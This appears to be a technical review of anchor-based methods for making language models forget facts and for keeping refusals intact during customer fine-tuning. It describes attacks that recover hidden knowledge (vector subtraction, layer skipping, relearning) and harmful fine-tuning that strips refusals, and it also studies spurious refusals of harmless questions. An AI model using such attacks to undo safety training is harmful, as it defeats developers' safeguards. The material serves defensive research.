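$$a'^{(l)}(x) = \begin{cases} a^{(l)}(x) + r^{(l)} & \text{if } x \in D_f \\ a^{(l)}(x) & \text{if } x \in D_r \end{cases}$$

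and training minimises the distance between the model's states and these targets. The retain examples $D_r$ are a random sample of the same size as the forget set.

LUNAR shifts every forget state by the same amount in the same direction, whereas the general anchor loss pulls each state towards a stored reference. The shifted states, which serve as the training targets, have the same average as the reference states but are as far apart from one another as the original states were. The targets therefore preserve whatever distinguished one forgotten fact from another at that layer.

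### One matrix and a closed-form solution

Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward block, which earlier research had linked to storing facts. The block expands the hidden state, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a final matrix, the down-projection, to return it to its original length. The layer then adds this output to the hidden state, so adding $r$ to the block's output also adds $r$ to the hidden state.

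LUNAR retrains only the down-projection matrix, usually in a single layer. Everything before the matrix is frozen, so its inputs don't change during training, and no nonlinear function stands between the matrix and the target. Finding the best matrix is therefore ordinary linear regression. If $H$ holds the inputs for every forget and retain token, and $A$ holds the desired outputs, the solution is

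$$\hat{W} = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top A$$

where $\lambda$ is now a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Computing the inverse is slow for a wide layer, so in practice Shen and colleagues use gradient descent, which converges on the best fit because the problem is convex. They estimate that LUNAR needs about a twentieth of the computation of methods that train the whole network.

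A closed-form solution guarantees the best available fit, but that fit may still be poor. If a forgotten question and a retained one produce very similar inputs to the matrix, no linear map can shift the first by $r$ while leaving the second unchanged.

Shen and colleagues choose the layer by comparing the redirected model's answers with two sets of replies. The first is a list of suitable replies, such as an apology for not having the information, and the second contains replies about harm or ethics. They pick the layer that makes the answers most similar to the first set and least similar to the second. Without the second comparison, a model redirected towards harmful requests might call a question about a T-shirt contract dangerous. The best layer was the 19th of 32 in Llama-2-7B and between the 16th and 21st in the other four models.

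### Results on invented contracts and authors

The main tests use TOFU's fictitious authors and PISTOL, a set of 20 invented contracts with 20 questions about each. Shen and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the whole dataset, then made it forget one author or one contract. They scored answers by word recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces, and combined the results into a deviation score:

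$$\text{DS} = 100\sqrt{R_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1 - R_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

A score of zero means the model reproduces none of the forgotten answers and all of the retained ones. The table also includes a model fine-tuned only on the retain set, so it never saw the forgotten facts.

| Model | PISTOL: LUNAR | PISTOL: next-best method | PISTOL: never saw the facts | TOFU: LUNAR | TOFU: next-best method | TOFU: never saw the facts |
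|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.8 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 31.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 26.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 5.9 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 25.2 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 | 21.6 | 38.3 | 21.1 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 29.1 | 28.0 | 13.2 | 21.7 | 34.3 |

LUNAR scored best everywhere, although its margin on TOFU with Llama-2 was negligible. The improvements in the paper's headline claim come from PISTOL and range from 2.9-fold over the best competitor on Llama-2 to 11.7-fold over the worst competitor on Gemma.

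LUNAR even beat the models that never saw the facts, although those are supposed to be the ideal. Those models scored badly because they guessed, and a guess about a contract often shares words with the right answer. The deviation score therefore rewards a model for declining. Direct Preference Optimization, which here trains the model to prefer variations of "I don't know", also benefits from this and was the runner-up in eight of the ten comparisons. The score doesn't measure how closely a model resembles one that never had the information, though declining is arguably better for users than guessing.

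A later paper, *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which LUNAR's first author co-wrote, tests whether the unlearned model favours true answers over false ones to the same degree as a model that never saw the facts. The test gives a p-value, and a low one means that the two models are distinguishable. With Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, LUNAR averaged 0.62 when unlearning 1% of the data, 0.54 at 5% and 0.16 at 10%, though individual runs varied widely. It still did better than the other existing methods at 5% and 10%. On PISTOL with Llama-2, it averaged 0.08. These results are much less favourable to LUNAR than its deviation scores.

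Shen and colleagues also removed common facts learned in the models' original training, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Word recall on the forgotten facts fell to zero in all five models with either set of reference prompts, while recall on other facts stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. This is a useful addition because facts learned this early are usually harder to remove. But zero recall again shows only that the model no longer gives the answer when asked.

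### Geometric Unlearning: working from a name

LUNAR requires the forget set itself, which may be the private data a company wants to stop handling. *Less is More* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Geometric Unlearning, which requires only the name of the person or thing to forget. The paper calls this name the "anchor", but the method's safety anchor is the set of stored safe states.

To build a safe reference, Tan and colleagues first collect a small set of prompts that reliably make the model refuse or express uncertainty, and record the hidden state at the end of each prompt in the last one or two layers. At each layer, they compute the mean $\mu$ of these states and use principal component analysis to find the directions, four by default, along which the states vary most. These directions span what they call the safe-behavior subspace. The mean and the subspace then stay fixed.

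Next, GPT-5 writes synthetic prompts containing the target's name, usually 20 to 30 for each name. They cover eight kinds of request, including biographies, comparisons and summaries, and are paired with placeholder answers such as "Not sure." The method runs these prompts through the model being trained and averages its hidden states over a short window of tokens around the name. Subtracting the safe mean gives the deviation $\tilde{z}$, which the training objective is designed to reduce in two ways.

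The centroid loss is the squared length of the deviation, $\|\tilde{z}\|^2$. This is the general anchor loss with one shared average as the reference. The fold-back loss deals with the deviation's direction. It splits $\tilde{z}$ into a part inside the safe subspace and a part $\tilde{z}^{\text{out}}$ at right angles to it, then reflects the deviation across the subspace by reversing the outside part. The loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the deviation and its reflection, which works out as

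$$1 - \cos(\tilde{z}, \tilde{z}^{\text{fold}}) = 2\,\frac{\|\tilde{z}^{\text{out}}\|^2}{\|\tilde{z}\|^2}$$

The loss is zero if the deviation lies entirely inside the subspace, because reflection leaves it unchanged, and 2 if it lies entirely outside, because reflection reverses it. A state exactly at the safe mean would need no fold-back loss, but training stops short of that point, and the second term pushes the remaining deviation toward directions in which safe states already differ from one another. Tan and colleagues mention in an appendix that their code implements this principle somewhat differently from the equation.

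Two further terms keep the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy. One applies to the tokens outside the window, and the other to synthetic prompts about other people, half of whom have names resembling the target's.

### Results and ablations

Tan and colleagues tested Geometric Unlearning mainly on TOFU. After Llama-2-7B was trained to forget a tenth of the authors, the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones was 0.058, and a general utility score fell from 0.623 to 0.598. Gradient Difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, had lower overlap and slightly higher utility on that model. But it needed the real data, and on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B its overlap was 0.347, compared with 0.060 for Geometric Unlearning.

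To check whether the synthetic prompts alone explained its results, the Geometric Unlearning paper also trained the competing methods on them. Most barely forgot anything. RMU's overlap, for instance, was 0.797. The paper concludes that the geometric objective is essential, but the comparison puts some of the competitors at a disadvantage, because a method that works by making the true answer less likely can't do much with a dataset in which the answer is "Not sure."

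The ablations are more informative. Tan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to forget 5% of TOFU, removing each part of the objective in turn. Extraction strength in the table is higher when the model needs to see less of a correct answer to complete the rest exactly, so lower values mean better forgetting.

| Version | Extraction strength | Word overlap | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.069 | 0.051 | 0.591 |
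| No centroid loss | 0.192 | 0.277 | 0.597 |
| No fold-back loss | 0.372 | 0.391 | 0.603 |
| No retain terms | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.201 |

Both anchor losses matter a lot here, unlike the anchor in JPU. The fold-back loss matters more than the centroid loss, which suggests that a single average is a poor target by itself.

Using more reference prompts clearly improved the results, up to a point. On Llama-3.2-1B, two safe prompts gave an overlap of 0.151 and a utility of 0.335, ten gave 0.058 and 0.508, and twenty gave 0.035 and 0.515. The poor result with two is unsurprising, because two states give very little information about the directions in which safe behaviour varies.

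Tan and colleagues also report that four directions captured 63% and 58% of the variation among safe states in the last two layers of Llama-2-7B, and that 16 directions captured 98%. They take this as evidence that safe behaviour occupies a small subspace. The four-direction figures are reasonable evidence for this, but the 98% figure may mean little, because a set of 20 prompts can vary along at most 19 directions. Larger subspaces brought no consistent benefit.

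The method's results depend on the name used in training. On Llama-3.2-1B, overlap was 0.060 when the synthetic prompts used the target's proper name, 0.352 when they used a misspelled name, and 0.415 when they used an alias. After training on the proper name, overlap stayed low when questions used an alias (0.113) or were paraphrased (0.095). So a developer has to know the right name when training, but a user can't easily get around the unlearning by using another one. Tan and colleagues expect weaker results for targets without a clear name, which would include most hazardous knowledge.

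### The safe reference, and models that rarely decline

LUNAR's safe reference is an average that sets the direction and length of one shared shift. Geometric Unlearning uses an average plus a set of permitted directions, and training pulls every target state towards this reference, which should also make the targets more alike. LUNAR acts on every token of a forgotten prompt, usually at a middle layer, while Geometric Unlearning acts only around the name and worked only near the end of the network. When Tan and colleagues applied Geometric Unlearning to the first or middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, extraction strength stayed near 0.5, compared with 0.17 for the last two layers.

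They also compared the two methods on Llama-2-7B. With the original data, LUNAR had an extraction strength of 0.127 and a utility of 0.513. With the synthetic data, LUNAR scored 0.174 and 0.312, while Geometric Unlearning scored 0.114 and 0.598. Without any retain data, LUNAR's utility fell to 0.010, so its single-matrix edit doesn't protect other knowledge by itself.

Both methods assume that the model already has a recognisable way of declining. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an unaligned model may not have one. For models without safety training, they propose using questions about nonexistent things as the reference in place of harmful requests, but this only works if the model admits ignorance rather than making something up. Fine-tuning can also weaken the habit of admitting ignorance. They found that harmful requests were the better reference for facts added by fine-tuning, while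 either set of prompts worked for facts from original training.

Models that take images as well as text seldom refuse on their own, so *ASRU* (2026) first uses a LUNAR-style edit to create the refusal behaviour. Its reference inputs pair images of people the model did not see in training with questions about private details. It computes the direction from the forget set to these inputs and retrains one down-projection matrix to move the forget set in that direction. The reference inputs represent a state of not knowing, which is easier to find in such a model than a state of refusing.

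Tan and colleagues don't test their method on a model that rarely declines to answer. The method would probably struggle with one, because it needs several safe states to estimate the subspace, and the experiment with two reference prompts shows how bad the results can be when that estimate is poor.

### Does redirection delete knowledge or hide it?

LUNAR's design suggests that it hides knowledge rather than removing it. The single-layer version leaves all the weights below the edited matrix unchanged, so they still compute the same hidden states for questions about forgotten facts. The edit then adds roughly the same vector to each of these states. In principle, anyone who knows that vector could subtract it.

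Shen and colleagues tried this attack on five models with PISTOL. After it, word recall of the forgotten answers was zero on four models and 0.16 on Qwen2-7B. They say recall stayed low because training never fits the targets exactly, so subtraction returns the states to slightly the wrong place, and a specific fact needs a precise state. That may be right, but recall on those four models was lower after the attack than before it, so the subtraction may have just left them declining to answer or writing nonsense.

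In another attack, they skipped the edited layers. They had redirected several layers as a precaution, including three in Llama-2. Recall rose to between 0.12 and 0.18 on four of the models and fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the answers were still wrong. Some of Gemma's were long runs of repeated digits, which suggests that skipping layers had damaged the model's ability to answer at all.

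LUNAR also remained effective when the weights were reduced to 4-bit precision, a step that can undo the small weight changes other unlearning methods make. The highest recall was 0.17. Recall on paraphrased questions never exceeded 0.04.

Shen and colleagues also tested their edit with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state at an intermediate layer directly into scores for words. After editing layer 19 of Llama-2, they found only unrelated words at layers 18 and 19, and they present this as evidence that the information is not recoverable there. The result at layer 18 can't support this, because the edit leaves that layer's states unchanged, as their own measurements confirm. The logit lens would have found the same unrelated words at layer 18 in the original model, which could still answer the question.

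None of these attacks trains the model further, as a relearning attack would.

Kim and colleagues give a reason to doubt that an edit at one layer could remove a fact. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and another on everything except the forget set. The second copy predicted 61% of the tokens in the forgotten answers, presumably because many are easy to guess from the preceding words. When they replaced its hidden state at the current token with the first copy's state from the same layer, it predicted all of them. The second copy had not been trained on the facts, so the missing information must have come from that one vector. So by some intermediate layer, the hidden state already contains the answer, and the later layers only have to read it out.

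The layer at which this happens varied widely between inputs. If the answer is complete before LUNAR's chosen layer, the edit is too late to prevent the model from working it out and can only keep later layers from using it. Kim and colleagues' method finds the relevant layer for each input and removes the part of the hidden state that points towards the answer. They did not transplant states from a LUNAR-edited model, so this argument rests on where LUNAR acts rather than on a direct test of what it leaves behind. An independent test in 2026 did recover much of what LUNAR had hidden, though it used only one model and synthetic data.

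Geometric Unlearning trains more of the network, but some of its results also suggest that it hides knowledge instead of removing it. When Llama-3.2-1B had to forget a tenth of TOFU, the method had the lowest word overlap of any that left the model usable, but the highest extraction strength of all seven, at 0.172. The model rarely gives the forgotten answer when asked, but it is more likely than the others to complete the answer correctly when given the beginning. The difference is modest, since at 0.172 the model still needs to see most of the answer first.

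Tan and colleagues also ran a small relearning attack on Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuning it on a fifth of the forgotten data for 30 epochs with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Word overlap rose by 0.13 with Geometric Unlearning, by 0.25 to 0.31 with four of the other methods, and by only 0.05 with RMU, which has no safe target. The results don't separate the fifth used in the attack from the rest of the forgotten data, so some of the increase may come from the model learning those answers afresh. Tan and colleagues accept that some of the suppressed behaviour remains recoverable and don't claim that Geometric Unlearning erases the underlying knowledge.

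## Retain-Anchored Attraction: moving forgotten material close to ordinary knowledge

A model trained to decline questions about one topic may also decline harmless questions that merely mention it, or give garbled answers to them. Ling and colleagues designed Retain-Anchored Attraction (RA²) to avoid this. Its anchors are hidden states from ordinary encyclopedia text, and training moves the hidden states of forgotten material towards them.

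### Harmless questions near a forgotten topic

Ling and colleagues want to protect what they call forget-adjacent utility. This is a model's accuracy on harmless questions when the prompt also contains something from the removed domain:

$$U_{\text{adj}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c,T}\big[s(f_\theta,\ T(x;c),\ y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a harmless question, $y$ is its answer, $c$ is context from the removed domain, and $T$ combines the context with the question. The score $s$ depends only on whether the model $f_\theta$ still gives $y$.

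Ordinary benchmarks miss this kind of damage. *Position* (2024), an early critique of unlearning benchmarks, replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with a phrase from the forget material. The accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell by 28%, while the original model's accuracy generally rose, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares this failure to a backdoor, where a trigger word makes a model misbehave. Unlearning teaches the model to map words from the forget set to the target state, so one such word in a harmless question can produce that state. If this explanation is right, replacing RMU's random target with a better one won't remove the trigger, but it should make it less harmful.

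Ling and colleagues use three tests. MMLU-Perturbed replaces a wrong option with a term such as "SARS-CoV-2". WMDP→MMLU puts a hazardous WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question, and scores only the answer to the MMLU question. They adapted this design from *SEPS* (2025), which found that most unlearning methods did badly when one prompt mixed forgotten and harmless questions. The third test, Bio-MNCP, keeps the question the same but changes the label above it, using labels such as "biosecurity risk" or "general biology". The question may be about a subject as far from biology as accounting.

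### How RA² chooses a destination

In Zephyr, the anchors are hidden states at layer 7. RA² runs the retain text through the model and collects token states until it has at least 5,000. It then picks 5,000 anchors by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the state farthest from those already chosen. It had collected 5,268 states, so this step discarded only 268. That probably explains why choosing the anchors at random instead changed the results by at most 1.5 percentage points.

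The anchors move throughout training, but only in response to retain text. RA² assigns each retain token to nearby anchors, moves each anchor a tenth of the way towards the weighted average of the states assigned to it, and rescales the anchor to length one. It does this for 100 warm-up steps before unlearning starts and at every step afterwards. When Ling and colleagues froze the anchors, the model still answered 41.2% of the hazardous biology questions, compared with 29.3% for the standard version.

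For a forget token with hidden state $v$, RA² finds the $k$ nearest anchors (three for Zephyr) by cosine distance, $d(v, r_j) = 1 - \cos(v, r_j)$. It gives each a weight and averages them to get a destination:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{-d(v,r_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_k(v)} e^{-d(v,r_i)/\tau}}, \qquad \rho(v) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(v)} \alpha_j r_j$$

$\mathcal{N}_k(v)$ is the set of nearest anchors, and all other anchors get a weight of zero. The temperature $\tau$, which is 1 in the experiments, controls how strongly the weights favour the closest anchor. The attraction loss is the weighted distance to the chosen anchors, averaged over forget tokens:

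$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(v)} \alpha_j\,\big(1 - \cos(v, r_j)\big)\Big]$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, there are three anchors, and $k$ is 2. The forget state is $(1, 0)$ and the anchors are $(0.8, 0.6)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, -1)$. Their distances from the state are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, so RA² ignores the third anchor. The other two get weights proportional to $e^{-0.2} = 0.82$ and $e^{-0.4} = 0.67$, which come to 0.55 and 0.45. The destination is therefore

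$$0.55\,(0.8, 0.6) + 0.45\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.71, 0.69)$$

and the loss is $0.55 \times 0.2 + 0.45 \times 0.4 = 0.29$. Training turns the state towards the destination. If the weights stayed fixed, the loss would fall to about 0.01 once the two pointed the same way.

When Ling and colleagues averaged over all the anchors instead of only the nearby ones, accuracy on the WMDP questions rose from 29.4% to 47.1%, so the model forgot much less. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so with a temperature of 1 even the most distant anchor gets at least 14% of the nearest one's weight. An average over thousands of anchors would then be almost the same for every token, and a single average also made a poor target in Geometric Unlearning.

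A second loss protects ordinary behaviour one layer higher, at layer 8. It has the same form as RMU's retain loss, with $\theta_0$ for the weights of the frozen original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h_\theta^{(8)} - h_{\theta_0}^{(8)}\big\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} + 260\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$$

RA² trains only the down-projection matrices of layers 5 to 8. Both losses are necessary. Without the attraction loss, the model forgot nothing, and without the retain loss, its MMLU score fell to 26.8%, close to random guessing.

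### What the anchors protect

In Ling and colleagues' featured comparison on Zephyr, RA² and RMU had about the same general accuracy on MMLU, at 56.6% and 56.4%. When a hazardous example preceded each question, RA² scored 43.0% and RMU 29.4%. The averages over ten runs are similar. The table also includes RMU-LAT, which adds adversarial training on hidden states to RMU.

| Model and method | WMDP biology (lower is better) | MMLU | MMLU-Perturbed | WMDP→MMLU |
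|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Zephyr, RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| Zephyr, RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 54.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU-LAT | 31.9 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 50.6 |

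When given the same biosecurity preface and question about plant pigment that the RMU model had answered with "This is a saaaa", the RA² model replied that the pigment was chlorophyll, found in the chloroplasts. It also answered a question about which blood cells carry oxygen, though with broken words such as "containtain" and "proteintein".

The best evidence that the destination matters is an experiment in which Ling and colleagues rotated the target away from the anchors. MMLU accuracy stayed at about 57% at every angle, and the amount of forgetting changed little. But accuracy on WMDP→MMLU was 44.6% with the target at the anchors, about 34% at 30 degrees to either side, and 24% at right angles. A developer who measured only general accuracy and forgetting would have missed this difference.

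RA²'s lead over RMU is less secure than the Zephyr results suggest. On Qwen3-8B, the hazardous example lowered accuracy by 16 points for RA² and 13 for RMU, so RA² scored higher only because it had already done less damage to general accuracy. RA² is also sensitive to the strength of the attraction. Increasing the weight on the attraction loss by a third lowered average WMDP accuracy from 30.6% to 28.1%, but it also lowered WMDP→MMLU accuracy from 44.6% to 32.6%. RA² forgot slightly less than RMU in the main comparison, which may explain part of its lead.

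The Bio-MNCP results deserve little weight. RA² scored 56.3% and RMU 50.0%, each in a single run, and the reported scores are consistent with a test of only 64 questions. If the test was that small, the two methods differed by only four answers.

In an appendix, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a gentler relative of gradient ascent that has no target state, scored 45.3% on WMDP→MMLU, compared with 41.8% for RA² in another of the appendix's comparisons. The two methods forgot nearly the same amount, but NPO's general accuracy was 2.4 points lower and it did slightly worse on MMLU-Perturbed. Adding retain anchors to NPO improved all of these scores and raised WMDP→MMLU to 49.1%. So the anchors help, but a method can do fairly well on WMDP→MMLU without them.

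### A refusal or an ordinary answer

An advantage of a refusal anchor is that users can see that the model won't answer, a goal that Shen and colleagues call controllability. RA² isn't designed for this. Ling and colleagues show sample outputs only for harmless questions, so it is unclear what the model writes when someone asks about the removed material. It may well give a fluent but false answer, since its later layers receive something close to ordinary text.

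False answers can themselves cause harm. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested several unlearned models with a question about a real pop star's widely reported crisis in 2007. One model invented a leaked sex tape, and another invented allegations of child abuse. The methods used to unlearn these two models did not use retain anchors, but like RA², they don't specify what a model should say in place of the forgotten material.

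Refusal can spread to harmless questions. Dang and colleagues tested two models that had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the forgotten answers. When "SARS-CoV-2" replaced a wrong option, the models lost 32% and 58% of their accuracy, compared with 19% for RMU. Dang and colleagues also found large losses with NPO, but in *BLUR* (2025) a similar change hardly affected NPO and cut RMU's accuracy from 61.0% to 49.7%. The size of the effect evidently depends on how each model was trained and tested.

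Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence about hidden-state targets in *Beyond Forgetting*. They replaced RMU's random vector with directions that represent particular concepts, which also changed the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. After unlearning with a direction for positive sentiment, Zephyr labelled 45% of negative film reviews as positive, compared with 13% before unlearning and 17% with a random target. A refusal direction led to refusals of harmless instructions. A developer who uses a refusal anchor therefore has to check for unwanted refusals well beyond the forgotten topic.

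These refusals need not be common. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduced JensUn, which trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forgotten facts. On neighbouring topics, 4.2% of the model's answers were refusals or repeated refusal words, ranging from 0.5% for space missions to 9.0% for subjects close to the Cod Wars.

Better training data can reduce the problem further. Peleg and colleagues trained a model to forget the Challenger disaster while still answering questions about the shuttle itself, other accidents, and unrelated things with "Challenger" in their names. With their refusal-based method, JensUn++, the model revealed none of the forgotten facts, even when asked indirectly. Its accuracy on the material it was meant to keep fell only from 51.1% to 50.5%. This approach requires a topic narrow enough for a developer to list the material close to it, which would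 be difficult for hazardous biology.

Nobody has yet compared refusal anchors with retain anchors on the same test. Ling and colleagues didn't include LUNAR or Geometric Unlearning. Their only refusal-trained baseline was JensUn, which fell to 24.0% on MMLU, so its scores on nearby questions mean little. Peleg and colleagues got much better results from JensUn with their own data, so the collapse may be due to the training set-up.

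On present evidence, a refusal anchor seems better for private facts about a person, where an invented answer could be damaging. A retain anchor makes more sense for a broad scientific field, where many users will have legitimate questions close to the forbidden ones.

### Relearning is untested

Ling and colleagues ran no relearning attack on RA², so its resistance to relearning is unmeasured. They did show that forgetting persisted in two tests that involve no further training: compressing the weights to 8 and 4 bits, and placing a harmless question before the hazardous one, where biology accuracy was 29.6%.

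One might expect some recovery because RA² acts at the same early layer of Zephyr as RMU usually does and changes only a few matrices. It leaves the later layers unchanged, so they may still hold much of the hazardous knowledge and lack only the hidden states needed to retrieve it. An attacker might need to retrain only the edited layers, and, as with JPU, the anchors would not hinder this.

Ling and colleagues' test on the Harry Potter books also suggests that traces of the forgotten text remain after RA². The method cut verbatim recall from 99.8% to 12.9%, slightly below the 14.2% of a model retrained without the books. But a measure of whether an outsider can detect that the books were in the training data barely changed, from −57.5 to −58.2, where the ideal is zero.

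*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that has done well against relearning. The method trains a small classifier to tell the hidden states of toxic text from those of harmless text that continues the same prompt. At the same time, it trains the language model to make the two indistinguishable while keeping its predictions on the harmless text close to the original model's. This moves toxic states towards harmless ones without storing any anchors.

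They then fine-tuned the resulting models on ten toxic examples. Unlearning had lowered the average toxicity of Gemma-2B's output from 0.486 to 0.215 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised it to only 0.257. With RMU, the same attack raised it from 0.356 to 0.579, above the original level. Training on 1,000 harmless examples had almost no effect on Sepahvand and colleagues' model. The experiments used small models and targeted a style of writing, which may be easier to erase than knowledge of biology, so RA² would need its own test.

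## Safety Bottleneck Regularization: holding the final hidden state in place during fine-tuning

Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR) uses its anchors to preserve an aligned model's refusals while the model is fine-tuned on a customer's data. JPU, LUNAR, Geometric Unlearning and RA² use their anchors once, before anyone else trains the model.

### The customer's training run

Lu and colleagues study a setting in which a company hosts an aligned model and sells fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, and the company trains the model on them and runs the fine-tuned model. A malicious customer mixes harmful requests and compliant answers into ordinary task data. Training lowers the usual next-token loss on the whole mixture, so the model learns to comply with harmful requests as well as to do the task.

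The company controls the training procedure, but Lu and colleagues assume that it can't read the customer's private data and therefore can't filter it. The company has only a few harmful requests of its own, the anchor prompts. It is a little odd to assume that a company can't read data on its own servers, but a defence that works without reading the data would also protect against harmful examples that a filter missed.

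### Why earlier limits failed

Among earlier defences, Lisa limits how far the weights move from those of the aligned model, Booster weakens updates in harmful directions, and Vaccine trains the model beforehand to withstand shifts in its hidden states. When Lu and colleagues trained for longer than usual, the harmful scores of these defences passed 30 within ten epochs, or passes through the data. They attribute this to redundancy. A large model has so many weights that many different settings produce the same behaviour, so a constraint that rules out some harmful settings leaves others available.

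In one of three stress tests of this idea, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples from BeaverTails while penalising the distance between its weights and the aligned model's. From step 60 to step 600, that distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. Ordinary training on film reviews, with no penalty, moved the weights by more than 2. A limit loose enough for that harmless task would therefore also allow harmful training.

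Another test penalised drift in the hidden states, averaged over all layers. This drift stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Here too, the harmless task caused more drift than the harmful one.

To test defences that block particular directions, Lu and colleagues used a very restricted form of LoRA. The change to each weight matrix was

$$\Delta W = BA^\top$$

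where $A$ was a random vector that they froze and $B$ was a vector that they trained. They tried eight random choices of $A$. The harmful score exceeded 65 every time, although the eight updates were almost perpendicular to one another, with cosine similarities below 0.01.

The mathematics explains part of this. The inner product of two such updates is $(B_i^\top B_j)(A_i^\top A_j)$, and long random vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the updates are too, whatever values $B$ takes. The gradient that trains $B$ is $(\nabla_W \mathcal{L})A$. It vanishes only if $A$ is in the null space of the full gradient, and a random vector has zero probability of being there. Some small step in $B$ will therefore reduce the harmful loss. The eight runs showed that many such steps can lead to a harmful model, which the proof doesn't establish, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

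These results are good evidence that a small change in weights or hidden states doesn't guarantee safety, but weaker evidence that limiting these changes can't work. Each distance test used a single penalty strength, and a strong enough penalty would stop the model from learning anything. Testing a range of strengths would show whether any of them blocks the harmful training but still lets the model learn the customer's task. The argument is also relevant to ProCon, AsFT and SafeAnchor, which hold a direction or a set of weights in place.

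Like the failed version, SBR limits how far hidden states can drift. But it applies the limit to only one layer, one token position and a few harmful requests, while the failed version penalized drift at every layer.

### The penalty

The model has no layers after the last one to work around a constraint there. Its next-token scores depend only on the final hidden state $h$ and the fixed token vectors $w_t$, so $h$ must differ between a model about to comply and one about to refuse. Lu and colleagues call this final scoring step a geometric bottleneck.

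Before the customer's training begins, SBR runs the aligned model on each anchor prompt and stores the final hidden state of the prompt's last token. The model picks the first token of its reply from this state. For every batch of customer data, SBR then

1. computes the ordinary next-token loss on the batch;
2. runs the current model on all the anchor prompts;
3. averages the squared distances between the new final states and the stored ones;
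4. multiplies this average by a weight $\lambda$, adds it to the next-token loss, and updates the model on the total.

The total is the general anchor loss, with the customer's next-token loss as the task loss.

An invented example with two dimensions and two possible first tokens shows how the penalty works. The refusal token has the vector $(1, 0)$ and the compliance token has $(0, 1)$. On some harmful request, the aligned model's final state is $h = (3, 1)$, so refusal scores 3 and compliance scores 1. The probability of refusal is

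$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^1} = 0.88$$

If harmful training moved the state to $(1, 3)$, the two scores would change places and the probability of refusal would fall to 0.12. The penalty for this move is

$$\lambda\big[(1-3)^2 + (3-1)^2\big] = 8\lambda$$

Now suppose the customer's data rewarded compliance with this request. Moving the state to $(1, 3)$ would reduce the next-token loss by 2. With $\lambda = 50$, the value Lu and colleagues use, the penalty for that move would be 400, and the state with the lowest total loss would be within 0.01 of the starting point on each coordinate. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty would be 0.8, and the state with the lowest total loss would be near $(1.55, 2.45)$, where the probability of refusal is 0.29.

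The penalty also discourages some harmless shifts. A shift from $(3, 1)$ to $(5, 3)$ would leave the probability of refusal at 0.88, but its penalty would also be $8\lambda$.

All of this requires the token vectors to stay fixed, as Lu and colleagues assume. If training could also change $w_t$, it could swap the two token vectors and make the model comply without moving its hidden state. A company using SBR would therefore have to freeze the output matrix during the customer's fine-tuning.

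The strength of the penalty in a real model is harder to judge because Lu and colleagues call it a mean squared error, which normally averages over the vector's dimensions, but their equation sums over them. With thousands of dimensions, summing would make the penalty thousands of times stronger for the same $\lambda$. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check the published code to see which version it uses.

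### Results

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, sorting news stories by topic, solving school maths problems and following open-ended instructions. For most tasks, they used 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful requests with compliant answers from BeaverTails. They trained for 20 epochs with LoRA, using eight anchor prompts, and measured the harmful score on 1,000 other BeaverTails requests. The table gives averages over the four tasks. The task score combines accuracy on the first three with a win rate against a reference model on the last.

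| Defence | What it constrains | Harmful score | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 70.70 | 78.07 |
| Vaccine | Sensitivity to shifts in hidden states | 62.53 | 73.34 |
| Booster | Harmful gradient directions | 62.33 | 73.66 |
| Lisa | Distance from the aligned weights | 52.45 | 73.50 |
| DeepAlign | Probabilities of the first few output tokens | 25.10 | 76.04 |
| SBR | Final hidden states on anchor prompts | 5.68 | 78.17 |

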